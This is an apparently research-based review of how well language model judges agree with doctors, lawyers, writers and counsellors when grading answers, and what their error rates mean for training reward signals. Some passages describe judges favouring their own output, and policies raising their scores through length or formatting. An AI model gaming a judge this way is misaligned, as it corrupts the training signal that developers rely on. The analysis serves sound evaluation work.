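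The study used *Kendall's tau* to measure how closely each judge's ranking of the four tools matched the physicians'. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average expected by chance. Four tools form six pairs, or 30 across the five dimensions.

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
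|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than chance largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on every dimension. The judges mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best but differed over the other systems.

A judge can agree closely with physicians on single criteria and still produce a result like this. Suppose physicians find that tool A meets 80% of its criteria and tool B meets 76%. A judge marks every criterion for A correctly but gives B credit for a quarter of the criteria it missed. B's score rises by 6 points to 82%, so the judge ranks it first despite agreeing with the physicians on 97% of verdicts. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out over many verdicts, but these all favour B.

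Without a rubric, a judge must also weigh qualities such as brevity and completeness against each other. A rubric sets those weights in advance, so two graders who would weigh them differently can still agree that an answer mentions a drug interaction. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using judges for overall preferences than against using them to mark criteria.

Rankings are much more robust when the answers differ widely in quality. Hisada and colleagues compared their Japanese rubrics with plain machine translations of the originals. Where the conversation was unchanged, the verdict flipped on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge marked unchanged criteria again. But the rankings of 18 models under the two versions still had a tau of 0.82, because the models' average scores ranged from about 0.29 to 0.63. In Feng and colleagues' study, the physicians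 rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a small difference in scoring could lead a judge to rank the two in the opposite order. Rollouts from a single policy are probably closer in quality, like those two models, than the 18 models were.

The physicians' ranking also calls for some caution. OpenEvidence ran the survey and collected the data, although outside researchers analysed the results. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Just over half of the graders had an OpenEvidence account, but graders without one also preferred its answers. Physicians agreed only weakly with one another, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability.

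### Whether the rubrics are right

All these figures treat doctors' opinions as the standard. Kaul and Khurshid tested that standard on HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark built from clinicians' own conversations with AI. They compared its 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines and similar documents. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had direct support in these documents and 28 contradicted them. The documents neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted the rest. Gemini 3 Flash did most of the checking, and Kaul and Khurshid lowered the 89% to 86% to allow for its mistakes.

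The criteria rarely conflict with official advice, but Kaul and Khurshid don't find this reassuring. Large studies have found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, and sometimes they have good reasons not to. In one published case, an 87-year-old woman's heart drug, diltiazem, was making her feet swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, whereas OpenEvidence, following guidelines, recommended more furosemide. A judge that applied a guideline-based rubric perfectly might have scored OpenEvidence's answer higher than the physician's.

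Some rubrics contain plain mistakes. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench criteria. For example, in a conversation about postpartum depression, an answer could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice about splitting or skipping doses of an antidepressant.

Other criteria are correct only in certain countries. The translated rubric for a chest pain case required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers met that criterion. When Hisada and colleagues changed the criterion to require the Japanese number, 48 of the answers met it.

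### The best figures as an approximate J

The kappa of 0.70 from Hisada and colleagues is the best basis for an estimate because it comes from current judges, ordinary patient questions and a nearly even split of met and unmet criteria. With that split, kappa is almost equal to J for a judge that accepts about as many criteria as the physicians do. So if the settled verdicts are always right, the best judges have a J of about 0.70, which is an error rate of about 15% if false positives and false negatives are equally common.

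The settled verdicts probably contain some mistakes. If their J is 0.9 (a guess) and the judge's errors are independent of those mistakes, the estimate of the judge's J rises to 0.78 and that of its error rate falls to about 11%. If judges and physicians tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's true J is lower and could be below 0.70. The median kappa of 0.78 in Li and colleagues' review would also suggest a J near 0.78, but only for judges that accept the same share of items as the experts, and the review's results come mostly from narrower tasks.

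The available estimate for factual accuracy is much lower, at 0.39 to 0.47, and applies to GPT-4.1. Newer judges may do better, but Hisada and colleagues don't give a separate kappa for accuracy.

The 0.70 also comes from a set with only one answer per consultation, each written by one of three commercial models, so it doesn't measure how well judges distinguish between rollouts for the same prompt.

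## How closely do judges agree with lawyers and finance professionals?

When lawyers have specified in advance what a good answer must contain, the best recent language model judges agree with them about as closely as lawyers agree with one another. The judges tend to do worse when the standard is vague, as it often is for the quality of a legal argument. There is less evidence on finance, and in one study the judge did much worse than the human graders.

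### Criteria written out in advance

Akyürek and colleagues designed the rubrics in PRBench to be easy to apply. Each criterion covers a single point, and most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. One finance question is about how to keep a liquidity ratio above the legal minimum after a shock to government bond spreads. An answer gains 10 points for stating the ratio's formula and 7 for recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance.

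Two experts and three judges marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The paper pools law and finance, so it doesn't show whether judges are better at one than the other.

| Rater compared with an expert | Kappa | Macro-F1 | J if the expert is always right | J if experts err too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
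| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Both J columns assume that each rater accepts about the same share of criteria, and the last also assumes that errors are independent. The two better judges score slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so they perform about as well as the expert overall.

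Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested newer language model judges on law alone. Practising US attorneys wrote research questions and listed the points that a correct answer to each must contain, including the authorities it must cite. Three attorneys and three of the model judges marked 341 of these points in 45 answers written by language models. Kappa between attorneys was 0.644, while each judge's kappa with the attorneys' majority vote was above 0.70.

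The paper gives false positives and false negatives as shares of all the points. We can work out the error rates from these shares because the attorneys' majority marked 67.7% of the points as met.

| Judge | Kappa | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.715 | 17% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.726 | 9% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 10% | 15% | 0.75 |

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as their judge because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and its two kinds of error were the most balanced. That choice makes sense for a benchmark, where balanced errors largely cancel out in the average score. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks safer for training, since it accepted about half as many unmet criteria as GPT-5.4 and had a higher J.

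As with the physicians' settled verdicts, comparing the judges with a majority vote makes them look slightly better relative to individual experts than they are. If attorneys err independently, their kappa of 0.644 implies a J of about 0.80 for each attorney and about 0.95 for their majority vote. Allowing for the majority's mistakes raises the judges' J to roughly 0.8, about the same as a single attorney's.

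The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. On that stricter test, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of answers, with a kappa of 0.71. Its false negative rate on single criteria was 10%. If these errors were independent, it would reject more than half of the fully correct answers, since each answer has seven or eight criteria, and kappa would be much lower. Most of its false negatives probably fell on answers that also failed another criterion. This judge's errors would therefore do less harm to a developer who rewarded only fully correct answers than one would expect from the 10% rate.

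These questions were also easier to mark than much legal work, because the attorneys kept only those with answers objective enough for lawyers to agree on. This excluded questions about strategy, negotiation and client counselling.

Counts in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) give a J of about 0.82 for a judge that checked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes against official answers. The judge accepted only 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, including some that were accurate but not specific enough. The human raters were two of the paper's authors rather than lawyers, so the result is better evidence of how well the judge matches answers to a key than of how well it applies the law.

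### Examination answers

Law examinations require a longer argument, and examiners' marks vary widely. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a German mock examination in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts. The markers had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18.

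In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked three legal experts to mark 50 answers to University of Zurich law exam questions. The experts' marks had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points on a 0-to-10 scale. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.49. The language model judge used the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, so an answer got a high mark only if all three models gave it one.

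Fan and colleagues then used the alternative annotator test to check whether this judge could replace an expert. The test sets one expert aside and averages the other two experts' marks for each answer. The judge wins on an answer if its mark is closer to that average than the excluded expert's mark is. The test repeats this for each expert, and the judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of them. The judge beat all three experts, winning on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

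Passing shows only that the judge is closer to the other experts than one expert tends to be, not that it is accurate. Passing is also easier when the experts agree less. Some of the judge's success may come from differences in how severely the experts mark, because a judge that marks near the middle will usually beat a harsh or generous expert. If the experts were equally severe and their errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large, even a judge that gave every answer exactly the right mark would win only about 70% of the comparisons, because the average of two experts contains errors too. This judge won 68% to 74% and is unlikely to be nearly perfect, so the experts probably differed in severity. The weighted kappa is well below the correlation, which also suggests that the experts used the scale differently.

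In GRPO, a judge's severity doesn't matter, but how it ranks answers to the same question does. The test doesn't measure this ranking, because Fan and colleagues drew the 50 answers at random from a collection covering thousands of questions.

In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, a judge's success on the same test depended on who wrote the answers. GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people, with a winning rate of 0.60 when one expert's marks served as the reference, but its winning rate on solutions written by language models was zero. Its correlation with human marks for reaching the correct result also fell, from 0.76 to 0.62. The results on model-written solutions are the relevant ones for training, which uses only model-written answers, though the sample of reviewers was small.

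Pooling judges can improve their agreement with experts. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German examination scripts in which a panel of three models had a weighted kappa with expert marks up to 0.15 higher than that of its best member. A panel can't correct an error that all its members share, though.

### When the rubric leaves a question open

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found such a shared verdict. Three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination, using the official grading rules and a reference answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but also handles several raters and graded marks.

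On ten answers to two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 both among the examiners and among three of the models that the researchers studied more closely. On the five answers to the other question, alpha was −0.34 among the examiners and 0.68 among the three models.

Three of those five answers caused most of the difference. The candidates had reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but hadn't cited the decisive section of the code. The grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave marks of 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the 6 to 8 range, and none consistently graded these answers like the strict examiner. The three models studied closely all identified the missing citation but treated it as minor.

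If the strict examiner is right, nearly every available judge makes the same false positive here, and a model trained on their grades could learn to leave out the decisive authority. This finding is based on three answers and one dissenting examiner. Developers who know about the gap can fix it simply by adding a criterion that requires the citation, as the attorneys did in Legal Research Bench.

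A rubric can also be too narrow. German examination law forbids markers to treat a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model answer. Markers also may not penalise a mistake again in later steps that follow logically from it. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on either kind of answer. A judge that rejected such answers would produce systematic false negatives, and training on its verdicts would steer the trained model towards one accepted line of argument.

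### The quality of legal reasoning

Agreement was weakest in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), which used ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. For each case, a legal expert and two automatic methods each chose a set of passages meant to explain the finding, making 30 sets in all. A second expert and three language models then judged whether each set supported the finding and whether it was sufficient to establish it.

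Kappa ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The highest value was for Llama 3.1 70B on sufficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The models often disagreed about the same document, while the expert's assessments were stable.

This is weak evidence about current judges. All three models were old, and many of the automatic extracts were barely readable (one consisted of "agreement . 7 . on"). The judges also had no list of facts to look for and had to decide what would be enough to establish a violation.

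Results for appeal judgments were better, and they don't fit a simple division between facts and reasoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AppellateGen*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score judgments that language models had drafted for Chinese appeal cases. Four legal experts reviewed 50 of them. The kappa between judge and experts was 0.452 on whether the appeal should succeed. On the four graded scores, the rank correlations were as follows:

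| What the judge scored | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.770 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.710 |
| Use of statutes | 0.630 |
| Facts | 0.453 |

The second and fourth rows show that judges agree with experts more closely on reasoning than on facts, the opposite of what we would expect if they were good at facts and bad at reasoning. The scoring instructions may explain why. To score the facts, the judge has to track what changed between two court documents that average more than 5,000 Chinese characters each. To score the reasoning in a successful appeal, it has to check whether the draft explains why the first court was wrong. A draft that reaches the wrong verdict is unlikely to do that, so the reasoning score may partly repeat the verdict score.

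Patent drafting fits the expected pattern better. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney and a language model scored the same drafts on five qualities. The overall correlation was 0.717, and agreement was closest on the quality of the figures. The correlation was only 0.103 for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects. The judge's marks for claim strength were still close to the attorney's on average. This can happen when a judge gives similar marks to drafts of similar quality, but those marks are almost no help in telling which draft is better. Only one attorney took part, so some of the low correlation may reflect that attorney's inconsistency.

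Even a judge that scores answers against a rubric exactly as lawyers do may fail to reward the better answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to assess answers that language models had produced at three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys compared two answers directly, they favoured the one from the higher level about 67% of the time. When they used a rubric, they favoured it only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Direct comparison also took the attorneys less than half as long, and it worked better for language model judges too.

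This test's weakness is its definition of a better answer. Snorkel AI, which worked on the benchmark, notes that the researchers created the quality levels by prompting, so the differences between levels might not resemble those between ordinary model answers. Rubrics might do better when answers differ in whether they contain the right points.

Few studies cover advice to clients. *PLawBench* (2026) covers client consultations, case analysis and drafting, and used three legal experts to choose a language model judge. Each expert's scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the group average. That average includes the expert's own scores, so the correlation between two experts would be only about 0.6 if their scores were equally spread out. Of the three candidate judges, Gemini 3 Pro was closest to the experts on consultations and case analysis but not on drafting, so agreement on one kind of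 legal work doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

### Finance

Written criteria made a large difference in finance too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks such as building financial models, the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' grades rose from 0.204 without a rubric to 0.627 with one. The comparison probably overstates the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for the no-rubric version.

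The human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with a lead expert's. Unlike in PRBench, disagreement among experts therefore can't explain much of the judge's shortfall. The human graders disagreed mainly over whether another professional could check, maintain and rely on the financial model, and rarely over whether the numbers were right.

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports higher figures for Chinese financial tasks, with kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 in a study with three finance professionals. The paper presents these as evidence that its judges match experts, but it describes them as averages over pairs of annotators, so they may measure how well the professionals agreed with one another. Neither finance study gives a judge's false positive and false negative rates, so PRBench's pooled estimate for law and finance is the best available J.

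## How closely do judges agree with writers and readers about good writing?

Judges agree with writers and readers about good writing much less closely than they agree with doctors and lawyers about rubric criteria. When neither text has an obvious fault, a general-purpose judge often does little better than chance. Small models trained on people's preferences usually do better, but only for the kind of reader whose preferences they learned.

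A medical answer can give the wrong dose, and a legal answer can miss the decisive statute, but a short story has no reference answer to check it against. It can only be judged by people's opinions, which differ.

### Two standards of good writing

Trained writers and general readers can have opposite preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 people from graduate creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by language models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers showed a roughly eightfold preference for the human writing, while the general readers chose the model's writing in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained writers also agreed with each other more about writing quality (a kappa of 0.41) than the general readers did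 (0.08).

No judge can match both groups, so a developer has to choose one. The choice matters less if the model writes unusually well. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and lay preferences fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after the models were trained further on a particular author's work. The paper suggests that this training removed the clichés and ornamental phrases that had let experts recognise machine prose. A model starting to learn from a judge probably still has those habits, so a judge that matched experts would train it to write differently from one that matched lay readers.

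### When is a disagreement an error?

Readers can agree on a text's qualities and still disagree about how good it is. For one pair of answers in *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters found the first warmer and the second more direct. But they split four to three over which was better, because they gave warmth and directness different weights.

A judge's "error" therefore has to mean failing to predict the preference of some stated group. Researchers usually estimate that preference from a majority vote or an average score, which is imprecise when there are few raters. If readers split 70–30, a majority vote of three raters will pick the group's favourite only 78% of the time, and a vote of five will pick it 84% of the time.

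Guidelines can reduce the disagreement. In *HoWToBench* (2026), 36 annotators with writing backgrounds trained on shared guidelines before scoring model-written texts from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71. Some of that agreement may reflect the guidelines' definition of good writing more than the annotators' own taste.

In a small study of AI-written research reports, a judge also agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the 50 judgments, while two experts who compared the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

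This is because either of two readers may hold the minority view, whereas a judge that always sides with the majority never does. The figures almost match the earlier short-story example, in which readers split 70–30 on every pair and the best possible judge agreed with 70% of them. They suggest that GPT-5.5 agreed with readers about as often as any judge could.

Ten pairs are too few to establish that, though. The 95% interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. GPT-5.5 matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. The experts were probably assessing the research as much as the writing.

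A larger study found the same pattern for written arguments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people recruited online compared arguments. Pairs of them agreed 56% of the time, and the judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. As with the doctors and lawyers, this comparison favors the judge, because it is compared with a majority while people are compared with one another. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) makes this point about its own results. When rating the diversity of stories, its judge agreed with the combined human verdict slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another. It did so slightly less often when rating quality, where the annotators had a stronger consensus.

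### How well judges predict preferences

The largest test of ordinary readers' taste, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), uses Reddit votes on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories. Both stories in a pair were written for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in votes in which the winner was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes. Vote totals don't show how often two readers agree.

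Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best general-purpose judge, choosing the more popular story 73% of the time. Two small open models scored 58% and 60%. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs of stories reached 78%. Having a trained judge write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which leans towards professional taste. They also trained a small model on 1,000 machine-written passages that professional writers had edited. The model learned to prefer the edited versions to the originals and to predict quality scores for both.

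| Texts compared | Whose preference | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acclaimed author and AI imitation | Assumed to favour the author | 560 | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Magazine stories and AI versions | Three experts | 72 | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Three professional writers | 603 | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| Acclaimed author and student imitation | Assumed to favour the author | 150 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
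| Chatbots' creative writing | Website users | 1,959 | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

The average includes two datasets in which nobody compared the texts. For these, the benchmark treats the acclaimed author's text as the better one. Much of the trained model's lead comes from distinguishing human writing from AI writing. A commercial AI-text detector, which isn't designed to measure quality, averaged 65.0%, slightly more than o3.

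The trained model predicted website users' votes no better than chance. Noise in those votes may explain this, but the result also fits the difference between professional and popular taste.

The edited drafts are the most relevant to training, because the texts in each comparison are versions of one machine-written passage. GPT-4o and o3 both did worse than chance on these drafts. They must have systematically preferred something that the writers disliked, because random differences of taste among the writers would only pull a judge's score towards 50%, not below it.

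Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested judges on pairs of texts in which neither contained an obvious mistake. They compiled 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese, screening out grammatical errors, factual errors and large differences in length. Three trained annotators scored each text for creative quality, and a pair counted only if at least two of them agreed on the better text. Fourteen general-purpose judges matched the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average. The best, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, matched it on 68.7% of the English pairs.

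One reward model that reasons before giving a verdict scored 81.8% in English. But two other models in the same series scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and general-purpose judges that reason at length did no better than the rest, so the high score doesn't show that reasoning is the solution.

Results also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0% of English poems but only 34.8% of English scripts. Judging by the percentages, each of these genres probably had only about 25 pairs, so a single judge's score means little. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, which looks more like a shared preference than chance.

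Judges did much better on practical writing when they had suitable criteria. In *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), five annotators with linguistic backgrounds compared pairs of responses to 300 requests for writing that ranged from business documents to literature, and they could declare a tie.

| Criteria given to the judge | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every request | 69% | 65% |
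| Written by experts for each field | 40% | 59% |
| Generated for each request | 79% | 87% |

A small model trained to apply the request-specific criteria agreed with the annotators 83% of the time. Specifying in advance what a good answer should contain helps here, as it does in law. Many of these requests also set a format, length or style, which is easier to check than whether a story is moving. The two responses always came from different models, which probably made them easier to tell apart than two rollouts from the same model.

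Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, o3 scored almost 13 points higher than OpenAI's earlier o1. But results from 2026 are mixed. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of 200 stories correlated on average at 0.44 with the median of three annotators. One annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40, so the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as a person did, though neither correlation is high. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge with people on 11 qualities of human-written stories. Kendall's tau exceeded 0.30 for only one quality, elaboration, and was 0.01 for surprise.

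### Close comparisons

Judges and writers agree less often when two texts are similar in quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models write 100 drafts and revise each one 20 times. Nine professional writers ranked sets of three texts: a draft, a random revision, and the revision that the trained model scored highest. Three writers ranked each set. Overall, the writers agreed with the model's preferences 66% of the time. They preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the model's scores for two texts differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, and 80% of the time when the scores differed by more than three points.

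Some of this decline may come from differences in taste, since writers probably disagree more with one another about similar texts. The effect on training is much the same either way, because the score is a weak predictor of which of two similar rollouts a writer would prefer.

Fein and colleagues found that agreement dropped sharply even on pairs of texts that should have been easy to separate. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then used their best reward model to pick the best and worst story in each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers compared each pair. The workers chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had predicted Reddit votes with 73% accuracy, did no better than chance on these pairs.

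The 57% isn't directly comparable to the Reddit figures, because it counts individual votes, while they compare a judge with the total of many votes. Still, the result for Claude suggests that success on human-written stories may not carry over to a model's own output.

### Length, ornament and machine-written prose

Judges have stylistic preferences that many people don't share, but it isn't always clear that the judge is wrong. For example, before Fein and colleagues balanced their data for length, the more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. A reward model trained without this balancing strongly preferred longer stories and was less accurate on the balanced test. It had learned a real pattern in readers' votes but relied on it too much. A policy trained with such a reward model can easily raise its score by writing more.

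Formatting is just as easy to exploit. *Judging the Judges* includes a check on 30 pairs of texts, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other in plain prose. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The human figure is unreliable because one annotator seems to have clicked at random.

The evidence that judges prefer ornate writing is less direct. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a language model that preferred a machine-written paragraph to the original by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, citing the machine version's imagery and emotional depth. The professional editors in their data tended to remove this kind of writing, including clichés and overworked metaphors. A preference for ornate writing would therefore explain why GPT-4o and o3 did worse than chance on the edited drafts, although nobody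 tested this by varying the ornament alone.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) found something similar in reviews of scientific literature. Two language model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, even those on which they agreed poorly with experts. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so differences in taste explain little of the judges' disagreement with them. The paper suggests that judges reward fluent, well-formatted text and pay too little attention to whether the cited literature supports its claims.

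Many judges are also biased towards machine-written prose. GPT-4o preferred the AI imitation to the acclaimed author's text in more than nine out of ten comparisons, though o3 did so in only about a third. In Xia, Peng and colleagues' *StoryAlign* (2026), existing reward models were worse at identifying the preferred story when a person had written it. Length doesn't fully explain this bias, because language model reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) preferred scientific papers by language models even though these were shorter than the human ones. A preference for predictable text doesn't seem to explain it either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that the later stages of a model's training made its own writing more predictable but barely changed how much it favoured predictable writing as a judge.

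Ordinary readers may share this preference. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the language model's story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of ratings.

A uniform preference for machine prose would also do little harm in GRPO, because it would raise every rollout's score in a group by the same amount. A judge would do more harm if it gave higher scores to the rollouts with the strongest machine habits, as GPT-4o and o3 seem to have done with the edited drafts.

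### What error rate does this imply?

When a judge must choose between two texts, guessing gives 50% agreement, so J is twice the agreement rate, minus 1. In the table, each benchmark's label counts as correct.

| Judge and comparison | Agreement | Error rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Reddit stories | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| Trained reward model, Reddit stories | 78% | 22% | 0.56 |
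| Average general-purpose judge, pairs from Ying and colleagues | 54% | 46% | 0.08 |
| Best general-purpose judge, English pairs from Ying and colleagues | 69% | 31% | 0.37 |
| o3, edited AI drafts | 41% | 59% | −0.17 |
| Trained model, edited AI drafts | 73% | 27% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5, research reports | 68% | 32% | 0.36 |

Differences of taste make most of these error rates too high. The effect is largest in the last row, because it compares the judge with individual experts, who often disagreed with each other. Correcting for their disagreement raises GPT-5.5's J from 0.36 to 0.90, an error rate of 5%. But if its true agreement with them were 54%, the lower end of the interval, the corrected J would be only 0.20. The other rows need a smaller correction because their labels combine several people's opinions and most of the datasets leave out pairs on which people were closely divided.

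The comparisons most like a training group are the edited versions of a single AI draft and the stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote for the same prompt. On these, the general-purpose judges had a J of about zero or below, while the model trained on professional edits reached 0.45 on the edited drafts. For the generated stories, the crowd's 57% to 41% split gives the reward model trained on Reddit votes a J of only about 0.16. If the crowd workers disagreed as much as the experts on research reports did, correcting for this would raise J to about 0.4, though the comparison is only between the best and worst of 64 stories. A judge that scores higher on such tests may not be better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the story judges with the best test accuracy gave worse results in training.

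## How closely do judges agree with counsellors and other advisers?

Recent language model judges agree moderately well with trained counsellors about what a supportive reply does, such as whether it comforts the user or takes the user's side. In most tests, judges have been much worse at finding the faults that counsellors find, though many of those tests used older judges. Researchers have studied emotional support and mental health far more than diet, and have barely studied everyday decisions such as whether to leave a job.

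Advice can also be judged by the user's rating, a counsellor's rating or its effects, and these can conflict. Suppose a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday out of spite, and the reply agrees. She may feel understood and rate the reply highly. A counsellor may mark it down for treating a guess about the sister's motives as fact. Whether the reply does harm depends on what happens between the sisters afterwards, which neither rater can know.

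### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured three things that a supportive reply can do:

- *Soothe*: comfort the user by acknowledging feelings, calming distress or affirming the person's worth.
- *Reframe*: offer another way of seeing the situation, by suggesting a different explanation, explaining a psychological pattern or gently questioning the user's moral judgment.
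- *Endorse*: agree with the user about why something happened or who is to blame, or raise the emotional temperature.

Each construct has three components. A rater decides whether each component is present and, if it is, scores its strength from 1 to 4. The construct's score is the average of the three, with absent components counting as 0.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two experts from a university counselling programme and two judges scored 60 of the replies. Lay people recruited online scored the same replies with a simplified rubric, about three people to a reply. The table gives weighted kappas.

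| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay average and Qwen3.8-Max | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

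On Endorse, both judges agreed with the experts' average much more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the experts, because an average, like a majority vote, is an easier target. Think of each expert's score as a shared opinion plus a personal error. Averaging two experts keeps the shared opinion and halves the variance of the errors. If kappa behaves like a correlation, the experts are equally reliable and their errors are independent, then

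$$\text{agreement with one expert} = \text{agreement with the average} \times \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

where *r* is the agreement between the two experts. When *r* is 0.40, a judge that always gave exactly the shared opinion would score 0.76 against the average and 0.63 against a single expert. Both figures are above 0.40, because the judge has no personal error of its own.

By the formula, the judges' agreement with a single expert would be about 0.64 to 0.68 on Soothe, 0.60 to 0.65 on Reframe and 0.53 to 0.54 on Endorse. A second counsellor therefore agrees with an expert more closely than either judge does on Soothe, and slightly more closely on Reframe. The judges may do better than a second counsellor on Endorse, but the experts' agreement of 0.40 with each other has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

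The Endorse figures may also be higher than they would be in training. Few replies endorse the user strongly, so the researchers chose replies that covered the full range of Qwen's Endorse scores. Rollouts from one policy would probably differ less on Endorse.

### What lay readers miss

Lay raters often missed endorsement. When both experts marked a component of Endorse as present, most lay raters also marked it in 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both experts marked it as absent, most lay raters agreed 86% of the time.

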